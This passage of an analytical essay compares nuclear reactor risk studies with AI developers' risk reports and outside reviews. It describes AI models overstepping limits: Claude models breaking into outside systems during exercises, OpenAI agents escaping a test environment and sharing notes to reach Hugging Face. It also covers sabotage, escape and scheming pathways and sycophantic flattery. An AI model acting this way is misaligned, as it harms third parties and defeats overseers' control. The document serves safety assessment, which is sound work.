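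The tsunami was on the list, but at less than half its real height. A reviewer who checked only whether the owner had considered tsunamis would have found no problem. Rasmussen's team had also considered floods and earthquakes, although Bartel writes that the team studied only events inside the plant. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by the team's conclusion that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk.

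An invented example shows how much one shared cause can matter. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two generators then has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, a blackout happens once in 100,000 years. Now add a flood that comes once in 1,000 years, cuts outside power and disables both generators in the basement. Blackouts become about 100 times as frequent, and a third generator in the same basement would make almost no difference.

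The same problem applies to neighbouring reactors. If each reactor has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down each year, the chance that three particular reactors melt down in the same year is 1 in 8 trillion. Multiplying one reactor's risk by 100 can give the right average number of melted cores across 100 reactors, but not how often several melt together, when staff and equipment are most stretched.

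### Counting melted cores

When Lewis and colleagues wrote their review, reactors of the relevant kind had run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melting. At the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years is about 2.5%, yet one happened within months of the review. Either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low, and a single accident is not enough to tell which.

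By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, about 3,700 of them in the United States. At the 1975 rate, one would expect 0.7 melted cores worldwide over that time. The observed rate depends on what one counts.

| What to count | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors only | 1 | 1 in 3,700 | 5.4 |
| Accidents worldwide, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,000 | 2.9 |
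| Accidents worldwide, with Chernobyl | 3 | 1 in 4,700 | 4.3 |
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 1 in 2,800 | 7.1 |

Reasonable arguments support each row. Chernobyl had a Soviet design unlike anything Rasmussen's team examined, so a strict test would exclude it, along with the operating years of similar reactors. Fukushima can be counted as one accident or as three, because three cores melted. Some critics would add earlier partial meltdowns at small or experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. Defenders can reply that the 1975 estimate was based on two American plants, and that Rasmussen's team warned against applying it beyond 100 reactors and about five years.

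All four counts are above the estimate, though two are within its stated factor of five. With 0.7 accidents expected, two or more would happen by chance about 16% of the time, and three or more about 3%. The record therefore suggests the estimate was too low for the world's reactors, but by less than a factor of a hundred.

The accident record fits less well with a defence of the study from the industry's side. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average accident rate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. If the true rate were 12 times lower, at 1 in 240,000, we would expect about 0.06 accidents worldwide by 2011. Yet even this defence found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13.

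Comparing the observed rate with the estimated rate cannot show how complete the list was. If the observed rate is four times the estimate, three-quarters of the risk may have come from unlisted scenarios, or the team may have listed every scenario but given each one a quarter of its true probability. Part of the scenario was missing at Three Mile Island, and an assumption was wrong at Fukushima.

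### Learning from near misses

Core damage accidents are too rare for engineers to learn much from them alone, so the NRC also studies accident precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage if something else had gone wrong. Analysts take the event as given and use event trees to estimate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too.

The first such study came out in 1982 and covered 1969 to 1979. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, analysts screened 19,400 reports from plant operators, examined 529 in detail, and found 169 precursors, of which 52 were significant. Three Mile Island ranked first, with a core damage probability of 100%, and a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama ranked second.

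That fire broke out in March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its report. It damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, and disabled systems that engineers had thought independent. Lewis and colleagues noted that nobody reading the study would have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. The team did add an appendix estimating a 1 in 300 chance that such a fire would melt the core. Reactors of this type had by then run commercially for about 200 reactor-years, with one such fire. Multiplying that rate by 1 in 300 gives a 1 in 60,000 chance of a melted core per reactor-year, a third of the study's total for all causes. One fire is a small sample, but it was enough to suggest that fires could be an important cause.

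Precursor analysis still depends on the analyst's model of the event. For the fire, Rasmussen's team treated the failure of four relief valves as random, but the valves failed because they had run out of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on one tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

People also have to recognise a near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and they noticed in time. A year later, Lewis and colleagues wrote that any precursors of unlisted major accidents had so far "escaped recognition", with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. At Three Mile Island, a similar valve later stuck open and the operators made a similar mistake.

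### Regulating what the model omits

Current NRC guidance on completeness uncertainty separates scenarios that analysts know about but leave out of the model from those that nobody has thought of. Analysts may screen out a known scenario if it cannot happen at the site or is too rare to matter. They may also use a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst. For example, if a flood comes once in 10 million years and is assumed always to melt the core, it adds only 0.2% to an annual risk of 1 in 20,000, so they can omit it. If neither method works, they have to extend the model or avoid decisions that depend on the missing part. A bounding analysis can still mislead if its inputs are wrong, as TEPCO's would have if it had assumed a 6-metre wave.

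Nobody can put a bound on the risk from unforeseen scenarios. To protect against them, the NRC relies on monitoring, several independent layers of protection, and safety margins, which make equipment stronger than the calculations require. Under its 1995 policy, risk models should complement these older protections.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, accused the NRC of cutting safety margins on the basis of incomplete and inaccurate risk studies. According to the group, these studies assumed that ageing caused no damage, that workers made far fewer mistakes than had been recorded, and that reactor vessels could not fail, even though embrittlement had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to shut down. The group campaigns for stricter regulation, but its objection is sound in principle. A margin protects against scenarios missing from the model, so a low total risk in the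 model is weak evidence that a plant can do without the margin.

Reactor studies, like SaferAI's cyberattack models, have been more reliable for comparisons than for totals. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that engineers had earlier used fault trees only to compare designs, because limited data and unforeseen mishaps made overall probabilities unreliable. The finding about small leaks was also relative, and it held up better than the comparison with meteors, which depended on absolute numbers.

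### A fixed plant and a changing model

Rasmussen's team had advantages that AI assessors lack. A reactor has one purpose, and a large release of radioactivity has to begin with melted fuel. The harms a general-purpose AI model could contribute to, such as an engineered pathogen, a stolen database or a false invoice, share no physical step. Reactors also keep much the same design for decades, so operators can collect failure rates for pumps and valves. Developers replace frontier AI models within months, and customers keep finding new uses for them.

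Touzet and colleagues cite a comparison that likens today's AI models to growing brains or biological cells rather than to aeroplanes or power plants. They add that laboratory tests are unlikely to make developers certain how a model will behave elsewhere. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett doubt that fault trees and event trees alone can give deep insight into catastrophic AI risks, which also involve economic, political and social factors.

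AI developers have some advantages over reactor operators. They can run a model through thousands of simulated tasks, which nobody can do with a real reactor, and they can log huge numbers of near misses. Shared causes of failure are still a concern, because millions of copies of a model have the same flaws, much as the same tsunami hit three reactors at Fukushima.

An estimate of total AI risk should therefore have wider error bars than the 1975 figure, whose own error bars were too narrow. Rankings may still be useful, but only if the list is broad enough. Rasmussen's team discovered that small leaks mattered by comparing them with the large pipe breaks that regulators already feared, and a developer that models only the pathways it fears most cannot make that kind of discovery.

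## Company risk reports and what outside reviewers found missing

Rasmussen's team used a list of accident sequences to estimate total risk, and outsiders then criticized the list. Since 2025 Anthropic has published similar arguments about its own AI models, using verbal ratings instead of probabilities. These arguments deal mainly with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

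### Nine pathways in the 2025 pilot

In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 as very low but not negligible. Anthropic used "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that misaligned actions by the model could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

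The pilot covers nine pathways, each ending in an intermediate event, such as ruined safety research, that could make a catastrophe possible later. Anthropic rated how often a model would have to misbehave to complete each pathway and how complex the hardest action would be.

| Pathway in the 2025 pilot | Frequency | Complexity | On the August 2026 list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across safety research | High | Low | Yes |
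| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Yes |
| Hidden weaknesses in code that help later models | Low | High | Yes |
| Corrupted training data for later models | Moderate | Moderate | Yes |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Low | Low | No |
| Escape to outside computers | Low | High | Yes |
| A lasting unauthorised copy inside the company | Moderate | High | Yes |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Yes |
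| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Yes |

Intermediate events can make a list easier to defend, as melted fuel did for Rasmussen's team, whose claim rested on physics. Anthropic made a looser claim of this type, based on its staff's judgement. It expected the overwhelming majority of the catastrophic risk in its scope to pass through one of the nine events, or through a similar event that the same safeguards would handle.

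Anthropic called the nine pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance overall. Later in the same document, it wrote that nobody deeply understands the full range of such risks and declined to argue that its "limited taxonomy of risks is sufficient". It instead made what it called a narrower claim, that the evidence in the report could be used to argue that any severe sabotage pathway was largely mitigated.

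That claim is wider in one respect, because it applies to pathways nobody has named. It depends on general findings that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. An unlisted pathway that required weeks of careful, secret work would run into all three obstacles, but one that required a single simple act might avoid most of them. Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence gave less reassurance about one-off actions.

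Leaks are the only pathway in the table rated low for both frequency and complexity. Anthropic thought they were the least well mitigated of the nine pathways and the most likely to cause a significant incident, although it expected them to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways. Other simple, rare actions would have been a good place for a reviewer to start looking for missing pathways in 2025.

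### From nine pathways to eight

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also published the first of its broader periodic reports, the February *Risk Report* (2026), in which sabotage was the first threat model. By August the company had renamed this threat model "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and its list had eight of the pilot's nine pathways, with leaks removed. SOFX, a news outlet, had already named the same eight in its coverage of an earlier Anthropic report, so the list was shortened before August.

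Anthropic may have dropped leaks because, in the pilot's assessment, they contributed little to catastrophes, and a list meant for catastrophes can reasonably omit such a pathway. But this removed the pathway that Anthropic had thought most likely to cause a significant incident. Unlike the two-row hospital list, which missed the largest possible loss, Anthropic's list keeps the pathways to very large losses and omits a pathway to a smaller, more likely one.

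Anthropic added no pathway to the list between the pilot and August 2026, although its models became much more capable. The pilot may have already identified nearly every important pathway, or anchoring may have kept later authors close to the old list. Either would leave the list unchanged, so its stability is weak evidence of completeness unless somebody also searched for pathways without looking at it.

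A report can cover less than a reader expects. In April 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. Three days later Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to clarify that certain paragraphs referred only to failures similar to those it had already identified in that model, not to all future alignment risks. Before the correction, a reader could have taken those paragraphs as reassurance about unlisted risks too.

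### How the August 2026 report divides the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that it calls Model 2. It has three threat models: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part divides expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, into three terms:

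total harm = harm through the eight listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment.

The first two terms cover misalignment that no one intended. The last covers misalignment that people or AI systems cause on purpose. The pilot excluded harms in which people's deliberate actions played a central role, so the last term covers at least some of what the pilot left out.

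The term for unlisted pathways serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios. Anthropic has to defend its claim that this term is small, so critics have something specific to dispute.

Anthropic then splits the harm through listed pathways by type of misalignment. Because it has already observed some misalignment, it has to argue that the expected harm from this known type is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It thinks unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all contexts is very unlikely, but that safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it existed. For unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably work.

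Eight numbered claims support this structure. The claim about unlisted pathways is number seven, "Threat modeling is sufficient".

### The argument for sufficiency

In outline, the seventh claim rests on the following steps.

1. Anthropic's staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to a catastrophe.
2. The eight pathways cover the possibilities they could think of.
3. For each of the eight, there is a strong case that it is unlikely, or that the company would detect or stop it before it caused a catastrophe.
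4. The expected harm through unlisted pathways is therefore low.

The third step helps to show that the listed pathways carry little risk (the first term of the sum), but it is not direct evidence about the unlisted ones (the second term). The conclusion therefore has to rest mainly on the second step, and the weakest point in the argument is inferring from "we could think of no others" that "the others carry little risk".

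Anthropic could fill this gap by showing that its staff would probably have found any important pathway that existed. The experiments with mechanics, doctors and search planners give reasons to doubt untested claims about how well people search. To test its staff's search, Anthropic could ask a separate group to build a list from scratch and count the serious pathways that appear only on the new list.

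A report can also argue, as the pilot did, that the safeguards and limits blocking the listed pathways would block the unlisted ones too. This was the better argument in 2025, because Opus 4's unreliability on long tasks was an obstacle to almost any elaborate plan. It has become harder to make. Unreliability on complex tasks was the pilot's first claim, but it is not among the eight main claims in the August 2026 report. The first claim is now that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose. If that claim is wrong, the risk estimates for listed and unlisted pathways could both be too low, which is the kind of link Everett and Dezfuli worried about.

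Anthropic's 186-page report has about two pages on the seventh claim and about twelve on the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Length is a crude measure, and it is hard to write much about pathways nobody has thought of. But the company could still report who took part in the search, which candidates they rejected, and how often a new incident or test had suggested a pathway not on the list.

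### From "very low" to "low"

In August Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change reflects a judgement about uncertain evidence more than a measured increase in risk. It had also become less confident in one part of its case after a hacking incident that year involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

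Anthropic describes four main limitations of the assessment. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. They might recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. These are mainly reasons to doubt the estimates for the listed pathways. They do not include the possibility that the list omits a pathway, although the seventh claim would fail if an important one were missing.

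The same report shows that a company can list a danger without controlling it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted a disclosure in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons. Filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off for a large volume of contractor traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. A longer list would not have helped, because nearly every developer's list already includes biological weapons.

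In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he was at first sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose. He found the report mildly reassuring, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers cannot check this from the published document alone.

### What METR examined

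METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of these documents. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the list of pathways in the most detail. METR saw the unredacted report and internal material, asked the company questions and interviewed one employee. It agreed with the claim that low risk on all nine pathways indicates low sabotage risk overall, and marked both the reasoning and the evidence for that claim as sufficient.

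METR, a well-informed outside reviewer, agreed with the conclusion and so saw no gap large enough to overturn it. But the review does not include a list of pathways that METR drew up independently, so it is a weaker test of whether the nine pathways are complete than of the arguments about them.

METR did find a gap, which it considered minor, in two of the pathways. It thought Anthropic paid too much attention to how a model might spoil the execution of safety research and too little to how it might steer that research. A model that persuades a team to spend a year on an unpromising question can set the work back without damaging any experiments. Anthropic's list included "sabotage of safety research", much as Rasmussen's included "small leak with operator error", but listing the scenario did not ensure that anyone had thought through the specific case.

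It called another problem significant: Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions needed for some pathways, mainly targeted sabotage and corrupted training data. The pilot's general argument is most reassuring where actions are complex. If one of these pathways is simpler than Anthropic assumed, the argument is less reassuring about that pathway, even though it is on the list.

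The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of the review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. For example, Anthropic first said that a certain kind of training pressure on the model's written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

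METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. That clarity helps readers judge the risk pathways the report lists, but they can't tell from it whether the list is long enough.

### The part before full automation

In May 2026 METR found a more serious omission in the part of Anthropic's February report about the danger that AI could automate AI research. METR objected that the argument did not account for a large acceleration of research before full automation, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

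AI could make research much faster before it can automate all of it. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work almost instantly while people must still do the other 20. The project now takes about 20 days, five times faster than before. An assessor who asks only whether AI can do the whole job will answer no and may miss this speed-up. The list included "automated AI research", but the scenario under that heading started too late to cover the period before full automation.

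Anthropic's August report includes an updated threshold for automated AI research, which concerns a doubling of the rate of progress compared with research without AI help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then both sides agreed that partial acceleration mattered but disagreed about how much had already happened, which is easier to settle with evidence.

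### Less access, and a narrower scope

Reviewers sometimes see less than METR did in 2025. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the reviewers' October assessment for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its publication review. With this access, reviewers can find a weak inference or think of a pathway that the report missed, but they are less likely to find a pathway that depends on a fact about the company that the report left out.

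Reviewers who are given more access may be unable to publish the evidence behind their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers move faster. The public therefore has to take more of METR's judgement on trust, although METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

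METR's own assessments are also limited in scope. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concentrates on "rogue deployment". This closely resembles one of Anthropic's eight pathways, in which an unauthorised copy of a model runs inside the company. The outline in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* lists a section of METR's report on what is out of scope, headed "indirect undermining of human control". Stating an exclusion is better than leaving readers to discover it, but a reassuring result on rogue deployment would provide no assurance about the excluded danger. If several companies and their main reviewer all concentrate on the same pathway, none of them may examine the excluded ones.

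### A second list for Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried the kind of independent search that would test a company's list of risk scenarios. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining an argument that Google DeepMind published in 2025 about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of those involved work at SaferAI.

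On scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's, DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would need to be as stealthy as the best humans, and it would need situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. If both are necessary, a model that lacks either cannot cause severe harm, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both.

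This argument could replace a long list of risk scenarios, because if every route to severe harm requires both abilities, nobody has to name the routes. But a single credible route that does not require both would refute the argument.

DeepMind had described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers brainstormed their own risk pathways, developed four classes of them in detail and asked what each would require.

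| Reviewers' class of pathway | Needs a misaligned model? | Needs stealth? | Needs situational awareness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model weakens safety systems, and a later model exploits the weakness | Yes | Generally no | Probably |
| Staff rely on AI so much that they lose understanding and control | No | No | No |
| A model directly causes severe harm | Yes | Less than DeepMind assumes | Less than DeepMind assumes |
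| An employee's mistake gives a model unsafe access or tasks | No | No | No |

The biggest differences are in the two classes that do not require misalignment. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of a cloud service. The change passes automated checks, and a colleague approves it without noticing that it makes a failure more likely. Later, an ordinary change in demand brings down services that hospitals, airlines and payment companies depend on. The failure involves no concealment by the model and requires no situational awareness, so a test that correctly found the model incapable of scheming would not have prevented it.

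Over-reliance on AI develops gradually. A team gives an AI system small tasks, then larger ones as it proves dependable, and checks its work less each year. Eventually the staff no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice or correct a fault. The reviewers considered this highly plausible unless oversight is strong, because organisations with decades of safety experience have also gradually become less careful. They rated the scenarios involving employee mistakes as moderately plausible. These ratings are the reviewers' own untested judgements.

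The reviewers also looked for historical counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. However, only the CrowdStrike incident meets the reviewers' own definition of severe economic harm, which is losses above $1 billion.

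### An omission or a matter of scope?

The main claim in the diagram of DeepMind's safety case is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The text often refers more narrowly to severe harm "via scheming", so DeepMind could reply that accidents and over-reliance are real dangers but outside the case's intended scope. The reviewers, however, understood from DeepMind that it had intended the broader claim, because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, employee mistakes are relevant to the claim, since they can defeat the oversight. The reviewers recommend either narrowing the claim or adding arguments about these other pathways to harm.

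DeepMind had already identified some of these risks but left them out of its safety framework. The framework covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, but not harm from mistakes or from several AI systems interacting, both of which DeepMind's researchers had discussed in other work. DeepMind had also noted several of the review's objections, for instance that AI agents can act faster than people and may have more opportunities to do harm. The reviewers add that the framework omits combinations of risks, such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned.

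The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it as research. They judged it as a basis for a release decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They considered its shortcomings typical of the field and praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

DeepMind's three threats have close counterparts among Anthropic's nine pathways: hidden weaknesses in code, sabotage of safety research, and sabotage of government decisions. If all three match, the formula for estimating a total from two overlapping lists gives 9 × 3 ÷ 3 = 9, which suggests that nothing is missing. But both companies were looking for harm from misaligned models, so neither list covered an aligned model that an employee connects to the wrong system. The estimate cannot account for pathways that both companies excluded from the start.

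One of the reviewers' scenarios involved a test environment with too much access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four real cases of this kind, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet.

### How to use an independent list

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that reviewers carry out their own pathway analysis before they study the developer's, first individually and then as a group, so that they are not influenced by the developer or by one another. Reviewers would then compare their analysis with the developer's and assess what each difference means for the safety case. The fault-tree experiments support this order.

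The reviewers also want developers to describe the whole system. A safety case about a model may omit the tools, permissions and staff around it, where many of the reviewers' pathways begin. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. A list that is adequate for one research group could leave out most of the risk for the wider company.

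A reviewer who finds nothing missing from a company's list of risks provides stronger evidence that the list is complete if she did her own analysis. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that the list lacks an important pathway. A reviewer who does her own analysis has a 60% chance of finding the missing pathway if there is one, while a reviewer who only reads the company's list has a 10% chance. If the first reviewer finds nothing, the probability that a pathway is missing falls to about 29%. If the second finds nothing, it falls only to about 47%.

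A review that finds an omission provides much stronger evidence than one that finds none. The company can add the pathway, explain why it is unimportant or narrow its claim, and outsiders can see which it chose. If six people working part-time found two classes of pathway that an argument had left out, a longer search would probably find more.

The reviewers' own list is also incomplete. They selected four classes to develop and name other topics that need investigation, including mass surveillance and the combined access of many copies of a model. At the end of the project, they reread the doubts they had written down in the first days and found several significant ones they had not had time to pursue. A company that treated their list as complete would still miss risks, so each new review needs some people who have not seen the previous list.

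## AI incidents compared with the lists that preceded them

An incident shows that a route to harm exists, whereas a reviewer who adds a route to a company's list can argue only that it is plausible. After an incident, outsiders can check whether the developer had listed the route. A longer list would help only if the route was missing, as the scanner company was from the hospital's fault tree. If the route was listed but appeared in an unexpected setting, as when an assessor plans for deceptive emails to office staff and one reaches a surgeon's private phone, the remedy is to test known dangers in more settings. If the assessor foresaw both the route and the setting but a safeguard such as the mail filter failed, the remedy is to check that safeguards work.

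### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

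OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked a model update before launch. Staff tested skills such as maths and coding, talked to the model at length, ran safety tests and gave the update to a small group of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and for the most capable models also with severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. No launch test measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, even though the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it.

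OpenAI had listed this danger in its Model Spec but not in its launch tests. The Model Spec entry gave little protection because nobody had turned it into a test that could stop a release.

The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One change trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but the trial users liked it, as people often like flattery. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the measurements were good.

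Open-ended testing had thus found a sign of a danger that the launch tests didn't cover, but the decision-makers gave it too little weight. OpenAI has since promised to let such doubts block a launch. It also noticed that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which made a fault that might once have been a nuisance more dangerous.

### Claude on the open internet

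Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed the four cases of unauthorised access by Claude models. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environments and left the connection open.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems and stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after failing to abort its task.

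The main threat models in Anthropic's February 2026 report were sabotage, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. None of the company's eight misalignment pathways describes a model that attacks strangers while trying to finish an exercise. In these cases, Anthropic later found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It had, however, already described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, the documents that accompany its models. Claude Fable 5, for example, had rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business.

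Anthropic concluded that the incidents were more severe than anything in its system cards but did not show a new kind of misalignment. It admitted that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them". The testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its proper bounds.

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, a month before the February report, but Anthropic did not find it until August. A list of risk scenarios can therefore omit a route to harm that already appears in the company's own records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and did not include the set that contained the incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further incident of similar severity. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic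 noticed nothing until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

The open connection doesn't explain every case of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

### Agents that reached Hugging Face

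In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems to look for material that would help them solve a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had designed the environment's controls to guard against unauthorised network activity, connections to prohibited destinations and poor visibility of what models did online. By this account, OpenAI had foreseen that a model might reach the internet, but its safeguards failed. However, OpenAI published the report after the incident, so it is weaker evidence of foresight than a list published beforehand.

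OpenAI had not expected the agents to cooperate, but the agents left notes for one another in an internal software service, and later agents reused what earlier ones had found. This kind of sharing can make estimates based on a single agent badly wrong. Suppose each run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out. A thousand runs that cannot communicate will produce one escape on average. Sharing discoveries doesn't change the 63% chance that at least one run finds the way out, but it means that every later run can use the same route.

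People at the company had seen parts of the problem for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the notes, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the software service, and take it offline |
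| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its network |

OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the notes. A longer list of scenarios might have helped them see it, but they also needed the observation another team had made in May.

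### Eleven months without a filter

From May 2025 to April 2026, a gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters affected the platforms contractors used to give feedback on the models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and that someone had applied a setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off the blocking of suspicious conversations and also the recording of them, which could have revealed the gap.

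The list included the danger but not the setting where the safeguard failed. Anthropic now says that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A list of every place where people could reach a model might have led someone to check whether the filters were running there. An STPA analyst who included the contractor platforms in her diagram would have had a fair chance of finding the gap, because she would first ask of each command what happens if nobody gives it.

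Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed on these platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it also concluded that other undiscovered failures of this type were more likely than it had thought. It raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". An assessor who uses a leak term should likewise treat an unexpected failure as evidence about others.

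### How well the cases fit the three kinds

| Case | What the developer had recognised | What it lacked | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Sycophancy, in the Model Spec | A launch test for it | Missing from the launch tests |
| Claude evaluations | Milder biased reasoning and recklessness | A test with an open connection and no proper solution | Unexpected setting |
| Hugging Face | Unauthorised internet access | Controls that could withstand cooperating agents | Failed safeguard |
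| Filter gap | Help with biological weapons | A check that the filters ran on every platform | Failed safeguard |

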